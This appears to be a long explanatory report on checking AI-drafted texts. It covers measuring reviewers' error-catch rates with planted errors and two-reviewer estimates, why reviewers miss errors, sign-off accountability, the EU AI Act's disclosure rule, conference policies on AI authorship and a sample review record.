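In *An adversarial human-agent loop can reconstruct the writing-is-thinking filter*, the pseudonymous author zby accepts that composing a text filters out weak ideas, but argues that a person can do the same thinking by challenging drafts. A solo writer has to produce sentences and judge them at the same time, whereas someone who has an AI produce the sentences can put all her effort into judging them. Her questions and those of AI critics filter out weak ideas if they expose the contradictions that would have stopped a writer.

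zby attaches conditions to this. The person has to remain the judge, the challenges have to be real attempts to find faults, and she has to know the subject well enough to recognise one. zby also concedes that the argument fails if people approve drafts without much thought in practice, or if the challenges catch no more than a good writer would notice while composing.

The editor of the phone report noted her own view before she read the AI's conclusion. She could meet these conditions by naming the weakest step in each draft's argument and asking for the best case against it. At the end, she would explain the argument to a colleague without looking at the text. If she can't say why the report recommends a trial instead of a law, she hasn't done the thinking, no matter how many drafts she went through.

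### Effects on opinions and variety

An author may not notice that a draft has changed her mind. Requarth (2026) argues in *Feels like thinking* that writers who use AI will insist their ideas are their own, although research suggests they may be unable to tell. If so, Gigot's test is less reliable than it seems, because an author can sincerely confirm as her own an opinion she took from the draft.

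An organisation can test whether AI drafts change its own writers' opinions. It could ask 60 writers to rate a proposal from 1 to 7, give 30 of them an AI draft that favours it and the other 30 one that opposes it, and have them all rate the proposal again after revising their drafts. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.31, so the test would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.9 points or more. A day later, the same writers could list the text's main claims and qualifications from memory. Comparing their lists with those of colleagues who wrote from scratch would show whether AI drafting weakens writers' grasp of the content.

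AI drafting could also make texts more alike. Cohen thinks that models trained on nearly everything tend towards bland prose, while human writers are shaped by the few things they have chosen to read. He adds that a model given enough of one person's work can now imitate that person. Albergotti cites research in which readers with graduate training in writing preferred human prose to ordinary chatbot prose, but preferred the AI prose once the researchers had trained the AI further on good human writing. Such comparisons measure how much readers like each text, so the AI texts they prefer could still resemble one another.

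Similar style is mostly a matter of taste, but similar judgement can mislead readers. Suppose five organisations publish reports on phone bans, all drafted by the same model, and the errors in their conclusions have a correlation of 0.4. By the formula for AI judges, the five reports are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9, independent opinions. A minister would probably count them as five because they come from different organisations.

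### Which wording to delegate

An organisation can delegate the wording to AI if a person can compare all of it with a short source that someone has already checked, and readers don't rely on it as evidence of what the author thinks. Summaries of the organisation's own articles meet both conditions, as do descriptions of studies written from a checked fact table. Translations do too if the reviewer knows both languages. The methods section of a scientific paper is often formulaic enough to delegate if the researcher who did the work reads it.

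Quotations should never be reworded, so software should copy them from the source and lock them. Authors should write their own opinion pieces and personal testimony, though they can still use AI to find objections and correct spelling.

A research report contains both kinds of text. In the phone report, the six inferences and the claims behind them might fill a page. The editor should settle the exact wording of that page, either by writing it herself or by checking each of the AI's sentences word by word against its source. If the AI's sentence is accurate and better than hers, she can keep it. The AI can write the rest of the report from the fact table, and the software should block any later edit to her page unless she approves it.

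## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The case for stopping at selected points of the 300-claim report depended on an assumed catch rate of 80%. An organisation needs to know its editor's real catch rate, and the figures managers usually have don't measure it.

### Signs that mislead

Suppose that 98 of 100 drafts are sound. A perfect reviewer approves 98 and one who approves everything approves 100, so their approval rates differ by only two points. A reviewer who rejects two drafts at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, reports that overloaded reviewers keep approving at the usual pace, so the institution seems from outside to work normally. But some of them approve whole batches with little examination, and others go by the applicant's reputation.

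A very short review time is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't check the work. An editor who approves 40 cited claims in ten minutes can't have opened the sources. A long review is much weaker evidence of careful checking. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations suggesting that doctors may take longer to edit an AI's reply than to write their own. A doctor can spend that time on the wording and still miss a dangerous mistake.

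Faster review isn't necessarily less accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave people a new display of an AI agent's work that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A manager who tracked only time or confidence could have wrongly concluded that checking had become more accurate.

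A high share of edited drafts can be just as misleading. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital pilot in which doctors and nurses used only 2.6% of the AI's drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, which counts the changes between the draft and the final text regardless of their importance, so deleting a cheerful opening adds more to the count than correcting a dose from 50 to 5.

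### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To find out what a reviewer catches, someone else can put known errors into a text and count how many she reports. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%. Suppose she also finds nine real errors in the same text. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the text contained about

9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors

and she missed six of them.

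Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Catching 12 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%, so the text may have contained anywhere from about 12 to 23 real errors. Measuring the catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted errors, which an organisation could spread over about 18 reports with five in each. A single report with five planted errors is weak evidence, because a reviewer who normally catches 45% of errors will miss all five about one time in 20.

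The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A set of 20 in the same proportions as the phone-report survey would have about ten unsupported inferences, six misplaced citations and four wrong extractions. If the set were 20 misspelled names instead, the reviewer might catch them all and still not learn whether she catches unsupported inferences. Even the AI checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested did better on some kinds of error than others, catching 67% of planted mistakes in formulas but 54% of those in cross-references. Omissions need a separate count because a survey of published claims doesn't cover them.

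A reviewer who flagged every claim would catch all 20 planted errors, so the test should also count the correct claims she flags. Planting errors also makes errors more common than usual, which can make her more alert. If a 300-claim report normally has three errors, adding 20 raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 8%, and she will probably catch a larger share of them than she normally would. Planting only a few errors in each of many reports reduces this problem.

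### Comparing two reviewers

An organisation can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Two people review the same text separately, and someone compares their lists. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found ten of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that she catches half of all errors. Her 15 would then be half of the total, so the text contains about 30:

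total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that both reviewers check the same version without seeing each other's notes or discussing the text. Someone must also remove false alarms and decide when two comments describe the same error. The estimate further assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed.

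That last assumption usually fails, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a text contains 20 easy errors, of which each reviewer catches 80%, and 20 hard ones, of which each catches 20%. Each reviewer then finds 20 errors on average, and about 14 are on both lists. The formula puts the total at about 29, which would leave only three unfound, but about 14 of the 40 are still unfound. The easy errors make the two lists overlap heavily, so the reviewers seem more thorough than they are.

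The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer can see, such as the omissions that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed. An organisation should therefore treat the two-reviewer figure as a minimum, and plant some omissions to test whether its reviewers notice them. However, the estimate will be much too high if one reviewer checks only numbers and the other only quotations, because their lists will hardly overlap.

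### Keeping planted errors out of the published text

A planted error could get published, so the safest test uses an old text. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes test papers made from articles that the journal *Neurology* published between 2004 and 2007, which the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read. The researchers got the authors' permission, put ten errors into each paper and kept a complete list of them in a separate file.

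An old report won't show how well the editor reviews this month's work, though, and she may guess that it's a test. For a report that is about to be published, the organisation can do the following:

1. Freeze the clean text and plant the errors only in a copy. The published version must always come from the clean text.
2. Record the original and altered wording of every planted error, including deleted sentences, in a list that the reviewer can't open.
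3. After the review, show her the list. Transfer her corrections of real errors to the clean text one by one, and leave out any change she made to fit a planted error, such as a conclusion she softened because of a false figure.
4. Have software compare the final text with the frozen one. It should block publication if it finds any difference other than an approved correction.
5. Delete the test copy and tell everyone who received it, so that nobody quotes from it later.

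Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not which texts contain planted errors. Telling them about the tests probably won't spoil the results, judging by one of the first experiments on peer reviewers.

### How much reviewers catch

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. The Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) gives their results. Of 420 potential reviewers, 221 sent in a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody on more than five. One group, who didn't know they were in a study, did no better or worse than the others. But with only about 44 reports per group, the trial could have missed a modest difference.

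A larger trial had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major errors, and the reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

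These trials counted the errors reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who found one fatal flaw may not have listed the rest. Most of the errors concerned research methods, so the figures don't measure how well people check a claim against its source. Still, journals relied on these reviewers, and most of them missed most of the errors.

Doctors have done about as badly at checking AI drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated vaccination advice, overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed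 the drafts were safe to use.

The same simulation shows why edits are a poor sign of checking. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the reply but left the error in. The simulation can't show how many mistakes these doctors would have made without AI drafts. Twenty doctors is also a small sample, but a true catch rate of 80% would be unlikely to produce these results.

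In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks. On others, it had either a defect that made the checks fail visibly or a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it on the screen.

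Review can work much better than this. According to *For the record*, a survey of research on software that writes medical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People may catch these errors because a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, and because a clinician who was in the room knows what the note should contain. Omissions were harder to spot, even in this setting. A catch rate from one kind of text may therefore be badly wrong for another, so an organisation has to measure its own.

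### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what share of each set was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of those cells on average, far more than when half were cancerous.

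Part of this is reasonable, because a doubtful cell is more likely to be healthy if most cells are. But it causes too many misses when a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. An editor who sees one wrong claim in 100 has the same problem. Better AI makes errors rarer, so she may catch a smaller share of them just as her organisation starts to trust the drafts more. Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when its prompt understated the error rate.

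Adding reviewers doesn't solve this if they decide by majority vote. In the 10% condition, a majority of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because most of them had the same bias. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of errors, the chance that at least two out of three catch a given error is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 35%. If one person's flag is enough, three reviewers catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. An organisation with several reviewers should therefore investigate every flag, even if only one reviewer raises it, although this will produce more false alarms.

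A misheard word or failed test prompts a reviewer to look closer, but a false sentence in polished prose gives her little reason to, because it reads like a true one. An error has to be visible to prompt more checking. One of 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more.

Reviewers also pay less attention after seeing one good draft after another. Another of those users said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". In the doctors' simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, and the researchers suspected that this made the doctors less attentive, but they couldn't separate this effect from tiredness, trust in the AI or lack of knowledge. An organisation can check for fatigue by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in the first and last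 30 claims of a session.

People who stop doing the work may lose the knowledge they need to check it. One interviewee felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. Dissanayake and colleagues connect this to a long-standing concern that people who only supervise an automated system get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. An editor who no longer reads studies would similarly find it harder to see that a school's choice to ban phones might explain its results. This is plausible, but the interviews don't show how quickly such skills fade or how many more errors people then miss.

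### What improves a weak review

The best evidence supports changing the feedback reviewers get. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned at once whether they had labeled them correctly. The other images were the real work, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. Among the known-answer images, 20% were cancerous for some users and 50% for others.

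Users who received the mix with 20% cancerous cells missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. Those who received the 50% mix missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Both groups got feedback, so the experiment shows the value of including many positive examples, not the value of feedback itself. An editor could practise similarly on old claims, half of them wrong. Each false alarm would take her a few minutes, which is worthwhile if missing a key error wastes ten hours.

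Epping and colleagues also asked some users for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. Doubts that a yes-or-no answer would have hidden then counted towards the result. With the 20% mix, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer. The probabilities were still off, so the researchers corrected them using the known-answer images. If p is the stated probability, the corrected value f satisfies

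ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where α and β come from comparing earlier answers with the truth. With α = 1 and β = ln 3, for example, the correction triples the odds, and a stated 25% becomes 50%. Correcting each person's answers and then the average reduced the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting only the individual answers made misses more common. Few organisations have nine people to check each claim, but a single editor can still write down how likely she thinks each claim is to be wrong, and a colleague can check those she puts above 10%.

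Training reviewers helps a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises ten trials. In the one that counted errors, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. ASAPbio, which collects information on peer review, notes that in a trial with *BMJ* reviewers the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist made almost no difference to how completely authors reported their studies.

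Choosing a reviewer who knows the relevant methods may improve review more than training everyone. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which some papers were randomly assigned an additional statistical reviewer, and those papers improved. If a test with planted errors shows that an editor catches wrong numbers but misses unsupported inferences, her organisation should ask someone trained in research methods to check the inferences.

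Some indirect evidence supports making reviewers write down a reason. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the system made them think before relying on it, though they liked such systems less. By contrast, reviewers in Godlee's trial who signed their reports found no more weaknesses than those who didn't. A useful written reason would name the passage that supports the claim and note any difference between the two. A reviewer can quickly write "Looks fine" about any claim, but would find it hard to supply a passage without opening the source, and software can confirm that the passage exists.

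None of these experiments tested smaller batches or rotation. Smaller batches should help if catch rates fall towards the end of a session. Rotating people between research and review might preserve their skills, and it would bring in reviewers who are new to the text. An organisation could test either change by assigning sessions at random, but the test would be slow, because reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75% takes about 150 planted errors under each arrangement.

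### When to tighten, relax or remove a review

An organisation should decide before a test what it will do with the result, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. The rules below assume, as before, that each check takes four minutes and an escaped key error wastes 600 minutes.

The review should be tightened if the catch rate is clearly below the one the organisation has been assuming. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would catch 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time, so a result that low justifies a change. The right change should depend on the kinds of error the reviewer missed. If she missed wrong numbers late in the day, she needs shorter sessions. If she missed faulty inferences all day, she needs a colleague with different knowledge.

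The reviewer should relax her checking only after correcting for the errors she misses. At a catch rate of 60%, checking a key claim breaks even if 4 / (0.6 × 600), or 1.1%, of key claims are wrong. If she finds errors in 1% of them, about 1.7% are wrong, so she should keep checking even though 1% is below the break-even rate. The same correction raises the number of clean audits needed before checking can stop from 352 to about 590.

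A review should be removed if it catches so few errors that it takes more time than it saves. If 5% of key claims are wrong, that happens when the catch rate is below 4 / (0.05 × 600), or about 13%. Catching 2 of 20 planted errors would suggest the rate is that low, but the true rate could still be as high as 30%, so the organisation should plant more errors before it decides. Removing the review doesn't improve the drafts, so another check has to replace it unless an audit by someone with a known catch rate shows that errors are rare.

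The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI model, the reviewer or the subject. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors in reports on schools may catch far fewer in a report on vaccines.

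## Signing off and answering for the text

If tests show that the editor catches no errors that the software misses, her organisation can stop paying her to check, but someone still has to answer for the phone report after publication. A head teacher may ask why it recommends a trial instead of a law. A researcher may complain that it misdescribes his study, and someone then has to correct the page and write to the ministry. If the ministry has already spent money because of the mistake, whoever published the report should bear some of the consequences.

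An AI system can probably explain the recommendation as well as the editor can, and it can draft the correction within a minute, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems capable of doing research on their own can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use these systems therefore have to oversee them, disclose what the systems did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. They have to answer those questions even if the AI makes no mistakes.

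Godlee's trial of signed peer reviews suggests that accountability doesn't reliably make people check better. An organisation that wants both accuracy and accountability has to arrange for each separately.

### When the signer can only take the blame

Critics of human sign-off object that a reviewer with no time to check and no power to refuse is only there to take the blame. For example, a reviewer who has 24 minutes for each of 20 reports a day can check a fifth of their 800 claims. If 5% of the claims are wrong, she receives 40 errors a day, and 32 of them go out under her name even if she catches every error in the claims she checks. The manager who set the 24-minute limit is responsible for most of them but does not sign the reports.

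More blame would help only if she could choose how long to check. In Lijo's model, if her share of the 600 minutes lost to an error rose from 60 to 300, she would start checking at an error rate of 5/(300 − 10), or 1.7%, instead of 10%. But if her checking time is fixed at 24 minutes, she can't check for longer in response.

The objection is right about this arrangement, but it is weaker when the signer sets her own checking time and can stop publication. If the director overrules her, his name should replace hers on the record. An organisation can also check how often its signers refuse. If audits show that 2% of reports are unfit to publish, and a signer sees 240 a year, she should refuse about five. If she reliably recognised unfit reports and could refuse them, the chance of a year without any refusals would be below 1%.

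### The European Union's disclosure rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

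The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which texts this covers. The phone report is covered if it appears on a public website, because it concerns public services. A memo on the organisation's internal network is not covered. An organisation outside the EU has to comply if it foresees that its text will reach readers in the EU. The rule also applies to text an AI wrote before 2 August if the organisation published it on or after that date.

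Under the text rule, an AI summary of a town council story on a newspaper's website needs a label unless someone reviews it. The rule does not cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. By that logic, the rule may not require a newspaper to label summaries it generates anew for each search, even though no editor could read them in advance.

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone can in practice approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval doesn't qualify for the exception, and neither does a written editorial policy on its own. One of the Commission's examples is a site where a second AI edits the articles and a person checks only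 the grammar.

The exception also lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after sign-off. If someone has an AI shorten the phone report the night before publication, the organisation has to label it or have a person review it again. Software that locks the signed version would prevent this from happening by accident.

The law requires a person to do the review, but a company can hold editorial responsibility, so each text doesn't need an individual's name on it. The Commission wants the responsible person, organisation or office to be easy to find, with contact details. It also treats the organisation, not the employees who work under its instructions, as the user of the AI system. A fine under this rule would therefore fall on the publisher rather than the editor, though her employer could still dismiss her.

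The guidelines don't specify how much fact-checking is enough. An editor who checked 60 of the phone report's 300 claims has examined its substance, but an authority might decide that nobody reviewed the other 240. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, adding a label is the cautious choice. Some publishers will hesitate to add one, because readers may trust a labelled text less than an unlabelled one that was reviewed less carefully.

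Organisations can comply without keeping a record of who reviewed each text. The first draft of a code of practice for the rule called for those relying on the editorial exception to log the reviewer's identity and the approval date, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code calls for organisations outside the media to describe their review procedures and staffing, but not to document individual reviews. The code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. An organisation that wants to prove later that someone reviewed the phone report needs to keep its own record.

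### Rules against AI authors

Scholarly publishers mostly agree that an AI can't be an author. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) summarises the rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for submitted work. The Association for Computing Machinery requires authors to be identifiable, accountable humans, and allows AI-generated content if they fully disclose it. The engineering society IEEE goes further and asks authors to identify the AI system, the sections it contributed to and the level of use. Brazil's national research council requires researchers to declare the tool and its purpose, and forbids presenting AI-generated content as human work.

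These rules ensure that a paper has a human name on it, but that person may not have read it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes its author's experience on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. At least 12 of the 42 papers he was assigned were poor and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty.

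The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their model. SODA had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer found it too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced consequences, and few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer.

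### STOC's video experiment

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a different approach for its 2027 edition. AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, as the programme committee notes in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, and such authors might be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. The committee calls its new rules experiments:

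- Each person can be an author of at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work.
- An author has to explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantive use, but not minor copyediting of their own text. All authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents.

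According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. At least one author must appear in it, and authors may use AI to prepare the slides or organise the talk, but not to present it. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof.

The limit of five hasn't kept the numbers down. The two previous editions had about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665. Some of those papers may since have dropped out, because STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The limit doesn't affect newcomers who submit one paper each.

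Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that it still mainly evaluates the paper.

The video shifts some of the work created by an AI-generated paper back to its authors. Someone who understands the work can record a talk in an afternoon, while someone who generated five papers without reading them has to learn all five well enough to talk for about two hours in total. This restores a little of the filter that Ma described.

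### What an explanation shows

A good talk is evidence that the speaker can describe the problem, say why the result matters and outline the proof. It is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because a speaker can clearly explain an argument that has a gap in it.

A talk also doesn't show who did the work. theHigherGeometer quotes the mathematician Giovanni Mongardi, who compares two people. One buys a finished paper, rewrites it and learns its contents. The other gives an AI a known question, then understands the answer and writes it up. Mongardi says nobody could tell them apart afterwards, although everyone condemns the first and some accept the second. This is a serious problem for a hiring committee that wants to give credit for a result. It matters less for the phone report, where readers need someone who can defend and correct the argument, whoever thought of it first.

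Another weakness is that nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions, so an author could read out a script that an AI wrote and that they don't understand. The test can also fail authors who understand their work but are nervous or speaking a second language. STOC will not notify authors of its decisions until 1 February 2027, so it is too early to tell how often either happens.

An organisation that produces a few reports a month can avoid the problem by questioning the editor live before she signs. A colleague could spend ten minutes asking her which study, if it turned out to be wrong, would make her withdraw the recommendation, and which parts of the report nobody checked. If she can't answer, she shouldn't sign yet.

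### What to record at sign-off

Most people disclose little more than which AI tool they used. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, objects that a statement like "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1, 2, and 3" gives credit but doesn't describe a method. She wants a full methods section, which could easily fill a page. Kretschmer's disclosure is short but more useful than most. He used an AI to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself.

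Readers of the phone report also need to know how people reviewed it. Xexéo proposes a scale for this:

| Level | Review |
|---|---|
| E0 | None |
| E1 | Automated checks only |
| E2 | A person reviewed selected parts or aspects |
| E3 | A person reviewed all of it |
| E4 | Several stages of review, or independent validation |

A single level for a whole report is too coarse, because E2 could mean that a person checked one claim or 299 of 300. Xexéo allows a separate level for each section or paragraph, which partly solves this. The scale also measures procedure, not quality. Rosenbaum's book went through rounds of editing and would probably rank as E4 despite its faulty quotations. The record should therefore include the number of claims checked and the reviewer's measured catch rate.

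Xexéo has similar scales for who controlled the writing (C0 to C4) and whether others could reconstruct the process (T0 to T4). He warns that more scales take more work and can make the labels look more precise than they are. The sample below applies each scale once, to the whole report. Its names and results are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Text | *Phone bans and exam results*, 300 claims. Ruth Hale, editor, locked the final version on 1 December 2026. |
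| Question | Hale set it on 2 November, before the search. |
| Conclusions | Hale decided to recommend a trial. The AI had recommended a law, and she rejected that because the main study covered only schools that chose a ban. Tom Brandt, a statistician who hadn't worked on the report, judged the evidence separately and agreed. Level E4. |
| Key claims | Hale compared all 30 with the source passages and corrected two. Level E3. |
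| Other claims | Hale checked a random 30 of 270 and corrected one. Level E2. |
| Software checks | Every reference exists, and every quotation matches its source. |
| Not checked by a person | 240 of the other claims (level E1), and whether the search missed studies in languages other than English. |
| Catch rate | Hale caught 16 of 20 planted errors in October. |
| Time | Five hours for Hale, who could have asked for more. |
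| AI use | The AI drafted the text under Hale's direction (C2). The organisation has the full logs, model versions and drafts (T3). |
| Withdrawal | Hale or the research director, Maria Costa, can withdraw the report without the other's approval. Readers can reach both through the contact page. |

The record lets a reader estimate how many errors remain. Hale found one error in the random 30 and catches about 80% of errors, so about 4% of the 240 claims that nobody checked are probably wrong, which is about ten errors. The sample is small, so the number could be anywhere from two to 50. Among the key claims, she corrected two errors and probably missed another 0.5 on average.

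Either of two people can withdraw the report, so a false key claim doesn't stay online while one of them is on holiday. Whoever corrects a claim should add the correction to the record. If readers report 15 errors in the first month, the estimate of ten was too low, and the organisation should check the remaining claims.

Few readers will want the whole record, so the report could carry a short note: "An AI drafted this report. Our editor checked the 30 claims behind the recommendation and 30 of the other 270. We expect about ten errors among the rest." An organisation that publishes such a note may look careless beside a rival that checked nothing and doesn't say so. Funders and publishers could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same record from everyone.
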